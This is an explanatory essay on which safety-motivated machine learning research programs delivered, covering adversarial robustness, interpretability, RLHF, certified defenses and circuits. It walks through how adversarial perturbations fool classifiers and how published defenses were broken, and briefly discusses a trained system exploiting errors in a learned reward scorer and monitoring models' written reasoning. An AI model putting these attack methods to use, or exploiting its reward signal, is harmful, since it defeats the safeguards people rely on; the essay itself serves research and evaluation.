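# Which Machine Learning Research Programs Justified by Safety Delivered, and Why Others Did Not

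## The research programs and what each one promised

Technical AI safety research looks for ways to find and prevent unintended behavior in AI systems. Since about 2013, researchers have justified several large machine learning research programs partly by saying they would help with this. Five stand out: making image classifiers resist tiny malicious changes to their input, drawing pictures of what a network responds to, training systems on human judgments instead of hand-written goals, proving that no small change to an input can alter a classifier's answer, and tracing the computation inside a network neuron by neuron.

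All five concern neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, often millions or billions of them. An image, for example, goes in as a list of pixel values. Layers of simple units called neurons multiply the values they receive by weights, add them up and pass the result on, until the last layer produces an answer. Training sets the weights. It starts with random weights, measures how wrong the answers are on a large set of examples, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many thousands of times. The trained network often works very well, but it contains no rules that a person wrote or can easily read. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares understanding it to working backward from a large compiled program, with the weights as the machine instructions.

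A classifier is a network that picks one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or the thousand categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. It can produce an essay or a computer program by repeatedly picking one and adding it to the text. The difference matters for safety research because researchers can count a classifier's wrong labels, but there is usually no fixed list of answers for checking a language model's output, so someone has to decide what counts as a mistake before measuring it.

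A theory of impact is the series of steps by which research is supposed to reduce a harm. For a method that makes classifiers harder to fool, the steps might be that vandals will put doctored stickers on stop signs, self-driving cars will misread the signs, the method prevents the misreading, carmakers install it, and fewer people die. Every step has to hold, but an experiment usually tests only one (here, whether the method prevents the misreading), so even an excellent result doesn't show that the others hold.

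### What the founding papers said

The robustness program did not begin as safety research. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify every image they tried by adding a change that a person could hardly see. They named such inputs adversarial examples. The paper treats them as a scientific puzzle: a network that does well on new photographs ought not to fail on near-copies of photographs it gets right. (Its other finding concerned interpretation. Random combinations of neurons looked just as meaningful as single neurons did, which was awkward for anyone hoping to read a network one neuron at a time.)

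The practical benefit offered at this stage was better accuracy. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reported that training a digit-recognition network partly on altered images cut its error on ordinary test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. The network also became somewhat harder to fool.

Most of the work that followed set a limit ε in advance on the size of the change. The attacker may add any perturbation r to an image as long as its size, measured by a norm, is below that limit (‖r‖ < ε). Under the norm that researchers used most, no pixel may change by more than ε.

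By 2017 the justification had changed. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) called adversarial examples a concrete safety problem that researchers could make progress on in the short term, and gave a doctored stop sign as an example. A few months later, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) opened with self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection, and concluded from its experiments that "secure neural networks are within reach." Those experiments used small images of digits and everyday objects, which are limited evidence for such a large promise.

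Not everyone in the program made this promise. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) described the game of size-limited perturbations as the fruit fly of the field, a tool for basic research and not a model of real security scenarios. Researchers used the game because it came with free labels. If the change is small enough, an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so nobody has to pay a person to check. The game was a proxy task, a measurable task chosen because success on it would be evidence of progress on the real goal.

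Researchers had been making pictures of what networks respond to since at least 2009. Two papers from 2013 applied such methods to large image classifiers, and they had even less to do with safety. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) presented the saliency map, a picture showing which pixels most affect a network's score for a given label. They offered it as a way to see what a network had learned and to locate objects in photographs without paying people to draw boxes around them, and their paper never uses the word "safety". In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted better models, and complained that without knowing why networks worked, engineers could improve them only by trial and error.

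Later papers gave broader reasons. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on generating images that show what a given part of a network responds to, described a growing sense that people need to be able to interpret neural networks. Four months later, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) named three purposes: gaining confidence about how a network will behave in the real world, detecting bias, and satisfying scientific curiosity. The first two could count as safety, depending on how broadly the term is defined.

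The founding paper of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gave safety as a secondary reason for the method. Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and scoring the results with a number called the reward, which normally comes from a formula that a programmer wrote. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out that nobody knows how to write such a formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Their method learns the reward from people who compare pairs of short video clips. They wanted to extend reinforcement learning to many more tasks, and also to help with the worry that a system might maximize its formula while doing something its designers did not want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had set out that worry for machine learning researchers a year earlier,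 and Christiano and Amodei worked on both papers.

The accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reversed the order by starting with safety. It described removing the need for hand-written goals as one step toward safe AI, because a slightly wrong goal can produce dangerous behavior. It also acknowledged that the method could be only as good as the human evaluator's sense of what looks right. RLHF was therefore promoted for both commercial use and safety from its first month, and both promises depended on the same mechanism.

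Certified defenses, which took shape between 2017 and 2019, prove that no perturbation within a set limit changes a classifier's answer on a given image. They answered the complaint that earlier robustness research relied on searching for the worst perturbation, which a search can miss. Mądry and colleagues had used such a search, though they spoke of guarantees. Szegedy and colleagues had noted in 2013 that a small enough bound on how much a network can amplify a change to its input would rule out adversarial examples. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) brought proofs to ImageNet, with a classifier that was correct, and provably unaffected by any perturbation of size below 0.5, on 49% of test images. The paper's abstract contains a theorem and benchmark figures, while the argument that such results would protect anyone came from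 the wider robustness program.

The circuits program began in 2020 with a far more ambitious idea of what an explanation should be. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) open with the microscope and the birth of cell biology, and ask what would happen if researchers spent thousands of hours tracing individual neurons and their connections. They made three claims, which they called speculative: networks are built out of understandable features, such as a curve detector; weights connect these features into circuits that carry out recognizable computations; and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. If the claims held, they could support a new field of study. In the slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah listed two "not at all easy" steps, understanding all the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights between them, and remarked that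 interpretability research did not generally aim at this.

The essay presents circuits research primarily as natural science. The safety case for it is easy to make, since a person who could read a network might catch a dangerous plan or a hidden flaw before the network acted on it.

| Program | Promised benefit | Intended route | Motives besides safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded robustness (from 2013) | Classifiers that attackers cannot fool | Train on the worst inputs an attacker could make within a size limit | A scientific puzzle; better accuracy on ordinary images |
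| Saliency maps and feature visualization (from 2013) | People can see what a network responds to | Highlight the pixels that matter, or generate images that excite a neuron | Better models; locating objects; curiosity |
| RLHF (2017) | Systems that pursue what people actually want | Learn the reward from human comparisons | Using reinforcement learning where no one can write a reward |
| Certified defenses (2017 to 2019) | A guarantee against every small perturbation | Prove the answer stable, image by image | Tighter theorems and higher benchmark scores |
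| Circuits (2020) | Networks that people can read like a program | Identify the features, then the weights that connect them | Founding a natural science of networks |

### How large the fields grew

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) surveyed safety research. Toner and Acharya worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which maintains a map of scientific papers grouped into clusters by which papers cite each other. A keyword search gave them 42 candidate clusters. They read titles to cut these to 13, then sampled abstracts and kept the eight clusters in which at least 40% of papers looked relevant to safety.

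Those eight contained 15,197 papers: 6,154 in robustness, 5,004 in interpretability and 4,039 in reward learning, which includes RLHF. The map had over 1.9 million papers in AI clusters, so the three areas made up less than 1% of the field.

The totals are rough in both directions. Each cluster includes papers with no bearing on safety, and relevant papers surely sit in clusters that the search missed. Applying Toner and Acharya's own estimates of relevance leaves somewhere between 12,000 and 13,000 papers. (The range is partly their doing, since the brief prints two different sets of percentages for reward learning.)

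One cluster of 4,406 papers, almost all about adversarial examples, made up over 70% of the robustness total. Hardly any robustness papers predate 2014, and growth sped up around 2017, when the security argument was gaining support. Toner and Acharya wondered whether the prestige of adversarial examples had drawn people away from neighboring problems. In interpretability, the paper by Zeiler and Fergus had more than twice the citations of any other. The European Union was a close second to the United States in interpretability output. Toner and Acharya suggest that European privacy law may explain the EU's high output, because companies feared a legal duty to explain automated decisions.

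Reward learning fit the safety label worst. Its clusters consisted largely of robotics papers, its most cited works dated from 2000 to 2009, and much of the research had other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. Counting the papers in a "safety" area therefore overstates how many researchers were trying to make systems safer.

### The case for robustness by 2021

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gave the program its most developed justification, eight years after the first adversarial examples. Its four-part roadmap covers robustness, monitoring (spotting hazards in a running system), alignment (giving systems the right objectives) and systemic safety (the security and good judgment of the institutions around them). The paper urged researchers to start early because safety measures need years of testing and because about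 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development, according to one estimate made for the US Department of Defense.

The roadmap's case for robustness is partly about attackers. If a company uses a network to detect intruders or malware, people will change their behavior to get past it. The roadmap also gives an argument that doesn't depend on attackers. Suppose one network scores how well an outcome matches human values, and engineers train a second network to raise that score. Training will steer the second network toward any outcome that the scorer wrongly rates highly, just as an attacker searches for images that a classifier gets wrong. On this view, the objective is worthless unless the scorer is robust. The argument applies directly to RLHF, where a learned reward is the scorer.

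Hendrycks and colleagues also warned that most research still dealt with small, norm-limited perturbations, and they advised against fixing on any one simplification. Malware, for example, has to get past a detector but does not have to look like a harmless program.

In a companion post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks and a co-author were franker about the aim. They wrote that much of the academic audience for the 2021 paper would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future. They also explained that image research was relevant to these risks because attacks on image classifiers were far stronger than attacks on text systems, so working with images let researchers practice against the most powerful adversary available. The post also includes the objection that little knowledge seemed to pass between robustness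 research on images and on text.

By this point one line of work had acquired three theories of impact: it would make classifiers more accurate, stop attackers, and keep future AI systems from exploiting errors in their own objectives. Evidence that bears on one may not bear on the others.

### Four levels of delivery

People who disagree about whether a program delivered are often using different standards. There are at least four:

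1. The program met its own technical goal, such as a target on a benchmark or a valid proof.
2. Builders of real systems adopted what it produced.
3. It reduced a real risk, so that some harm became rarer or less severe.
4. It did so sooner or better than would have happened anyway.

A program can pass one of these tests and fail the next. Hendrycks and colleagues mention copyright filters. Suppose researchers build one and prove that no perturbation below some small ε will make it miss a protected picture. The proof is correct, so they have met their technical goal. A large video site then installs the filter, which counts as adoption. Uploaders respond by rotating each picture a few degrees, which changes the pixels by far more than ε, and just as much pirated material gets through as before, so the filter has not reduced harm. Even if it had stopped the pirates, we would still have to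 ask whether the site, which had lawsuits to fear, would have built an equally good filter within the year anyway.

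## Four explanations of why programs delivered or failed

The imaginary copyright filter failed because its builders assumed that uploaders would make only tiny changes. Some critics think the real robustness program made the same mistake. Others accept the researchers' choice of problem but blame the way they measured progress on it. Defenders reply that the critics are judging basic research too early. A fourth group thinks a program's success depends mostly on whether companies can use it to improve their products. One person can hold several of these views, but they lead to different advice about what to fund.

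### The wrong problem

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) made the most thorough case that the robustness program was working on the wrong problem. Four of the five authors worked at Google Brain, including Ian Goodfellow, who had helped found the program.

Gilmer and colleagues defined an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to make a model err. The input does not have to resemble one that the model gets right. Anyone who claims that a defense improves security therefore has to supply a threat model: what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows and can submit, and whether the defender can respond after seeing the attack. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers into five classes by what the attackers can submit, and looked for a real system that matched each class.

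| Class of attack | What the attacker may submit | Realistic example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed too slightly for anyone to notice | No convincing one |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems ordinary to a person | A disguise that beats a face-recognition camera without alarming the guards |
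| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam; malware that still has to run |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

The pirates in the boxing example can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will tolerate the result. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a product or service where an attacker would need a subtle change, though an attacker might prefer one because it takes longer to detect.

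They then worked out the rules that more than fifty defense papers shared. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ, within the usual size limit ε, that maximizes the model's error L(x + δ, y), where x is an image drawn at random from the data and y is its correct label. These rules come closest to the indistinguishable class, for which there was no convincing example, but fit even that class badly. Sliding a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet it changes so many pixel values that the perturbation has a large norm.

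Gilmer and colleagues also examined the real dangers that the defense papers mentioned. Someone who wants a self-driving car to run a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. A driver could subtly alter a license plate to cause a wrong ticket, but a human will look at the photograph if anyone contests it. A clear spray that overexposes the plate works better. A check altered to fool the bank's machine still has to get past a teller. Malware authors face statistical detectors, but they can rewrite their code freely and have no reason to keep it similar to a randomly chosen earlier program.

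The simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues called the test set attack, is to submit unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Against a model that misclassifies 5% of ordinary images, this takes 20 tries on average. A defense that raises the error rate to 10% cuts that to 10 tries. Many of the defenses they reviewed did raise this error rate.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point, in a dissent printed in the paper. He argued that in security, how often errors occur matters less than whether an attacker can easily find and repeat them. He wanted researchers to estimate how often attackers would be present. For one defended model, an earlier calculation had shown that the undefended model was the better choice if attackers of the assumed kind were present less than 7.1% of the time. His dissent weakens the argument based on the test set attack, but it doesn't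 answer the objection to the stop sign example.

Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which was the best defense available for this toy problem and had not yet been broken under the standard rules. When they altered only the background pixels, leaving the digit easy to read, the classifier's robust accuracy was 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, in a median of six tries and without any knowledge of the model.

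Gilmer and colleagues still saw value in studying attackers. They praised an older spam filter designed to catch spammers who misspelled telltale words. Such a filter still makes mistakes, but it addressed a tactic spammers were using at the time.

Catherine Olsson (2019), in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, explained to outsiders a distinction that was often confused. Invisible changes that flip a classifier's answer are an unsolved research problem because nobody knows how to build a network that ignores them as reliably as people do. That can justify studying them even if no criminal ever uses one. A real-world threat model needs an actual attacker who would gain from using this method instead of easier ones. Olsson thought that experts usually knew the difference and that journalists and policy people often missed it. One reader replied that many of the papers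 themselves blurred it, perhaps because researchers thought they had to describe a threat to get published. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a blog commentary on Gilmer and colleagues, suggests that researchers studied the attacks because they were fun and because one short equation defined them, so nobody needed to know anything about spam or cars.

Alex Ray, a machine learning researcher, was harsher in a later forum comment. Ray remembered conference rooms full of posters on variations of ε-limited attacks. Nearly all included claims of some benefit for safety or alignment, and Ray thought nearly all of those claims were wrong. Ray argued that training on the errors a team can see removes only those errors, and that defenses against one kind of attack did not reliably stop another. Ray allowed that a strong enough adversary, working over a wide enough range of inputs, might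 eventually produce a robust model. This is one person's recollection, but it agrees with what Gilmer and colleagues found in their fifty-odd papers.

### Misleading measurements

Researchers can also choose a reasonable problem and then fool themselves about their progress. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) put much of the blame on this in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They argue that researchers concentrated on improving target metrics and neglected rigorous, standardized testing. The resulting improvised defenses seemed to work, but later tests showed that most of them were flawed.

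Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still gets right under the strongest attack anyone has tried. Finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard in general (no known method can do it efficiently in every case), so an attack can miss it, which makes the score too high. A defense can therefore score well just by making the attack's search fail.

Gilmer and colleagues described one warning sign, which they called hardness inversion, in which a paper reports that its defense does better against a more powerful attacker than against a weaker one. Thorough tests can't produce this result, because the powerful attacker could always copy the weaker one. By 2018, three papers had shown that 18 published defenses were less robust than their inventors had reported.

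Nicholas Carlini, who broke many of these defenses, told alignment researchers in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that checking them should have been easy. An attacker can run gradient descent, the procedure that trains a network's weights, on an image's pixels instead to increase the network's error. Carlini said he could test a new image defense in two days, yet more than nine thousand papers had brought very limited progress.

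Bad measurement explains the wasted papers better than it explains the lack of progress. Carlini also showed that the best results under a stronger standard test from 2020 leveled off over the following four years. He suggested that the problem might have been too hard, since the attacker has complete access to the model and controls every pixel.

Schwinn and colleagues call for simpler, reproducible and more measurable objectives. This is in tension with Gilmer and colleagues' advice to study realistic attackers, whose success is hard to score automatically because no formula can decide whether an altered photograph still clearly shows the same person. As a compromise, Gilmer and colleagues suggested writing down several families of changes that preserve content, training on some and testing on the rest.

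A measurement can also be accurate and still track the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) calculated a general capability score for each language model from its results on ordinary benchmarks, then checked how closely various safety benchmarks followed that score. A companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, covers dozens of openly available models and reports that about half of the safety benchmarks followed it closely. These included benchmarks of truthfulness, agreement with human preferences, and robustness to a fixed set of hard inputs. Tests in which attacks adapt to the particular model followed capability much less. A lab could therefore raise its scores on many "safety" benchmarks just by building a more capable model.

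### Judged too soon

People who defend a research program with little to show often argue that it may still lead to something useful that nobody can foresee. Luigi Galvani, for example, wrongly believed that animals produced their own special kind of electricity, but his experiments led to Alessandro Volta's battery, which Galvani could not have named as the purpose of his research. Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, holds that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques and products, though he also urges researchers to analyze problems that matter. "Always" is hard to support, because we remember Galvani for the battery and have forgotten most wrong theories that led nowhere.

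A tighter argument for studying simplified problems first is that a classifier can't be robust to every change that leaves a cat recognizable if it fails on the tiny ones. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on attacks against language models, say that passing the small-perturbation test is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. They say that even this toy problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, and they think that researchers who can't make progress on a carefully defined problem have little hope with a vaguer one. They ask authors to say whether a paper is about a real vulnerability or about scientific understanding, and want reviewers to judge it accordingly.

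Carlini (2022) gave a different reason for working under tight limits in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, a retrospective on an influential attack paper he co-wrote. He explained that constrained attacks are harder, so anyone who can carry them out can also carry out the easier ones. This is a good argument for using constrained attacks to show that a system is vulnerable, but it doesn't carry over to showing that a defense is safe, because a defense that stops a constrained attacker may still fail against an unconstrained one.

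On this view, knowledge counts as a result even when nothing gets safer. In his slides, Carlini (2021) cared less about whether a defense was robust than about whether researchers learned something from it. In the 2022 essay, he thought researchers had at least learned what robustness means, even if they could not achieve it.

The problem may also persist. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR.AI, disputes the common assumption that models will become robust as they become more capable, citing weaknesses in superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaZero. It warns that many plans for aligning advanced AI will fail if the systems involved are exploitable. If the paper is right, even slow progress on robustness is worthwhile.

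People who hold this explanation can always ask for more time, so we can test it only if we know what would count as success and by when. Good evidence would be someone applying a method from the simplified setting, with its main idea intact, to a system people rely on. Citations are not enough, because a paper can collect thousands of them from other papers on the same toy problem.

### Commercial usefulness

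Companies decide what goes into their products, and they prefer methods that make the products better. They are less likely to adopt a method that lowers accuracy or slows a model down, even if it would prevent harm. On this view, adoption is strong evidence of what companies need but weak evidence of how much safety a method provides.

The summary of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 80 papers on safe AI development between January 2022 and July 2024, sorted into nine approaches. Two further approaches had attracted academics and nonprofits but produced no papers at the three companies. Companies keep some research private, so publication counts alone could miss a thriving approach. Delaney and colleagues therefore also considered what incentive each company had to pursue each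 approach.

The same reasoning can make a success look smaller. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns funders that work close to what AI companies have reason to do anyway may often have little impact, because a donor who pays for it may only save a company money. A commercially useful program can therefore be widely adopted without making things safer any sooner.

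But money isn't the only influence on corporate research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues drew 1,178 safety and reliability papers from a set of 9,439 on generative AI, written at leading companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They found that company research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, with less attention to problems after release, such as bias. They attribute the shift to both commercial pressure and concern about existential risk. A method developed for commercial reasons can also still be useful for safety, as with spam filters, which make money because they stop a real attack.

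### What each explanation predicts

Most people who hold these views have argued about only one or two programs. Extending their reasoning to all five gives predictions we can test against the record.

| Program | Wrong problem | Misleading measurements | Judged too soon | Commercial usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded robustness | Even defenses that hold within ε fail to stop real attackers | Scores collapse under better attacks, then rise steadily once testing is sound | Its methods help to protect later systems of other kinds | Companies skip it where it costs accuracy, and pay for it where attacks cost them money |
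| Saliency maps and feature visualization | Accurate pictures don't help people catch a model's mistakes | Convincing pictures fail simple checks | Later, more reliable tools grow out of them | Companies use them where customers or regulators want explanations, accurate or not |
| RLHF | It works where people can judge the real task, and fails where they can't | Ratings rise while errors that raters miss remain | A method first shown on simple simulated tasks proves useful years later | Companies adopt it quickly because it improves products, whether or not it reduces risk |
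| Certified defenses | The proofs are valid but cover changes that no attacker has to stick to | They avoid the robustness program's false results, because a weak attack can't inflate a proof | Proofs extend to larger and more realistic changes | Few companies accept the loss of accuracy and the extra computation |
| Circuits | Correct explanations don't help with safety decisions | Explanations fit chosen examples and fail on others | Practical tools appear once researchers can identify features reliably | Support depends on whether it helps companies debug or improve models |

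Some of these predictions are hard to tell apart. If nobody installs certified defenses, the proofs may cover the wrong attacks, or companies may be refusing to pay for real protection. We would need to know whether the defenses stop actual attackers when somebody does install them. Certified defenses are more useful for testing the measurement explanation. They removed the main source of inflated scores, so if they still protected nobody, poor measurement can't be the full explanation.

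### Where the explanations conflict

Whether solving a simplified problem helps with the real one depends partly on how the solution works. A network that learned to see more as people do might resist many kinds of change, including ones its designers never considered, whereas one tuned to a single norm might resist only changes that are small under that norm. Gilmer and colleagues thought the latter had happened by 2018.

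Passing the small-perturbation test is necessary only for perfect robustness, which also weakens the argument that it is a necessary step. A social media site can ban a user after one bad upload and let other users report what its classifier misses, so a classifier that fails the test may still be good enough. Gilmer and colleagues proposed a different necessary step, resisting crude, random changes before taking on the worst case.

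Interpretability researchers and their critics disagree about whether people must understand a model before they can control it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants researchers to be able to read models' inner workings before models become overwhelmingly powerful, and compares the goal to a highly accurate MRI scan. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) instead favors training models in ways that make dangerous plans unlikely, and monitoring the reasoning that models write out in English. Reading that reasoning is much easier than probing a model's internals, but monitoring it works only if models keep reasoning in readable text, which Segerie thought about 60% likely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since turned from full reverse engineering toward more practical goals, so interpretability researchers also disagree among themselves about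 how much understanding control requires.

People also disagree about whether safety gains can be separated from capability gains. This matters most for RLHF, which some count as a safety success and others as a capability gain. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers not to work on whatever improves with capability anyway, but the correlations they report between safety scores and capability can't settle the dispute over RLHF. If every leading lab applies a good safety method to its best models, safety scores will rise along with capability, and the method will look unnecessary because everyone uses it. Ren and colleagues themselves say that the ideal is to find training methods that tie safety to capability, and such a method would produce the same high correlation.

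People also disagree about whether anyone could have foreseen the failures. Gilmer and colleagues published their warning in July 2018, before most of the nine thousand papers existed. But experts have also expected too little of some work. When Carlini and his adviser submitted their attack paper to a security conference in 2016, reviewers rejected it, saying it had no real insights and no clear motivation. By 2022 it was the sixth most cited paper from any computer security conference, although Carlini attributes most of that to luck and calls citations a terrible measure of impact. Ren and colleagues found that intuitive arguments poorly predicted which safety benchmarks would correlate with capability.

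In 2018 anyone could have worked out fairly well who would attack a stop sign and how, without running an experiment. That kind of reasoning could not have predicted what researchers would learn from ten years of trying to fix the classifier.

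## Did robustness to small perturbations make image classifiers safer?

Image classifiers became much harder to fool on the benchmark researchers chose, but there is no good evidence that this made anyone safer. Researchers spent much of their effort on defenses that they wrongly believed had solved the benchmark problem.

### How a tiny change flips an answer

The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten categories such as cat, truck and airplane. Each picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, so a network receives it as 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8/255, or about 0.031, which is eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale of an ordinary image file. This limit is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where the perturbation δ is the list of all 3,072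 changes and the norm ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest change.

A very simple classifier shows why changes this small can matter. Suppose it multiplies each value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" otherwise. Some photograph of a cat scores 0.5. An attacker who knows the weights lowers every value that has a positive weight by 8/255, and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each of these changes pushes the score down, so together they move it by

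(8/255) × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₃₀₇₂|).

If the average absolute weight is 0.01, this comes to 0.0314 × 3,072 × 0.01, or about 0.96. The score falls from 0.5 to −0.46 and the answer becomes "dog". (A pixel that is already black can't get darker, so on a real picture the shift would be somewhat smaller.)

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because its effects mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01, noise typically moves the score by about 0.017. A classifier can therefore be very stable under random noise and still be easy to fool for someone who chooses the direction of the change.

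Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that, for small changes to its input, a neural network behaves much like a single weighted sum. In place of the weights, the attacker uses the gradient, the rate at which the network's error grows as each pixel value rises. This works extremely well. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public leaderboard of defended networks, lists one ordinarily trained network for comparison. It correctly labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures, and 0% once an attacker may use the 8/255 allowance.

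### Training against the worst case

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues wrote the defender's task as a single formula, and the strongest defenses still build on it:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and θ is the network's weights. The loss L grows as the network's answer gets worse. S is the set of allowed perturbations, in this case every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255. The inner maximum over δ represents the attacker's search for the perturbation in S that makes the loss largest. E averages that worst-case loss over pictures and labels drawn from the data distribution D. The outer minimum over θ represents the defender's choice of weights to keep that average low. Without the inner maximum, the formula describes ordinary training.

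If the worst-case loss on a picture is close to zero, no allowed perturbation can fool the network on it, which is why Mądry and colleagues spoke of a guarantee. Nobody can compute the worst-case loss exactly, so the researchers approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point within the limit and repeatedly moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. After each step, it pulls any value that is more than 8/255 from the original back to the limit. Adversarial training runs this attack on each batch of training pictures and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked versions.

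To test whether PGD was finding perturbations close to the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but conceded that a few isolated, much worse perturbations might exist. The result is good evidence about gradient-based attacks, but it doesn't prove that PGD comes close to the true worst case.

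"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reported that adversarial training lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%. The adversarially trained network scored 45.8% under a 20-step projected gradient descent (PGD) attack. The paper called these results "still far from satisfactory". Networks trained against a simpler one-step attack overfitted to its narrow range of perturbations, and PGD still fooled them. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same category for every picture, so robustness seemed to need much larger networks than ordinary accuracy did.

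### Defenses that hid the problem

Adversarial training was slow and lowered accuracy, and many researchers proposed alternatives. Some of these cleaned up the picture before classifying it, some added randomness, and some tried to detect altered pictures and reject them. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods.

The following year, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had just accepted. All nine papers argued that their defense held up even when the attacker had full access to the network, but none offered a proof. Seven of the defenses unintentionally relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker, which left the adversarial examples in place.

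A defense can round every pixel value to one of a few levels before the picture reaches the network. Changing a pixel slightly usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The attack fails and the defense gets a high score. But the perturbations that fool the network still exist, and an attacker only needs another way to find them. Athalye and colleagues ran the defense as normal to get the network's answer, then computed the gradient as if the rounding step did nothing. Since a rounded picture looks much like the original, this approximate gradient was good enough. Against defenses that used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Other defenses processed the picture so many times that the gradient shrank to nothing or became extremely large, and for those they rewrote the problem in different variables.

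Of the seven defenses, four dropped to 0% accuracy under these attacks, and two others to 5% and 9%. The seventh, tested on handwritten digits, kept 55%, though Athalye and colleagues showed that its central idea provided no protection in principle. The two defenses that did not hide gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under the new attacks, in line with their original results.

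*Obfuscated Gradients* also listed symptoms that should have made the inventors of these defenses suspicious. An attack with no limit on perturbation size, for example, can turn any picture into any other, so if it ever fails, the attack is broken. Trying 100,000 random perturbations should never turn up an adversarial example that a gradient attack missed. The inventors could have run these checks on their own defenses in an afternoon or so.

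Researchers responded by testing their defenses against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the defense under test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defense papers including such an attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and broke every one, in most cases reducing the network's accuracy to that of a baseline without the new defense. They chose the thirteen to cover a range of ideas, so the sample isn't random, but they did not drop any that turned out to be hard to break. They sent their results to the inventors before publication, and all but one group, which never replied, acknowledged that the attacks worked.

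These attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Often the inventors of a defense had tested it with an attack that broke an earlier defense, without adapting the attack to the new one. Some had set the attack to maximize a quantity that did not track success, so even a perfect search would have failed. Others combined their idea with adversarial training but trained against a weak attack, so the result was less robust than adversarial training alone.

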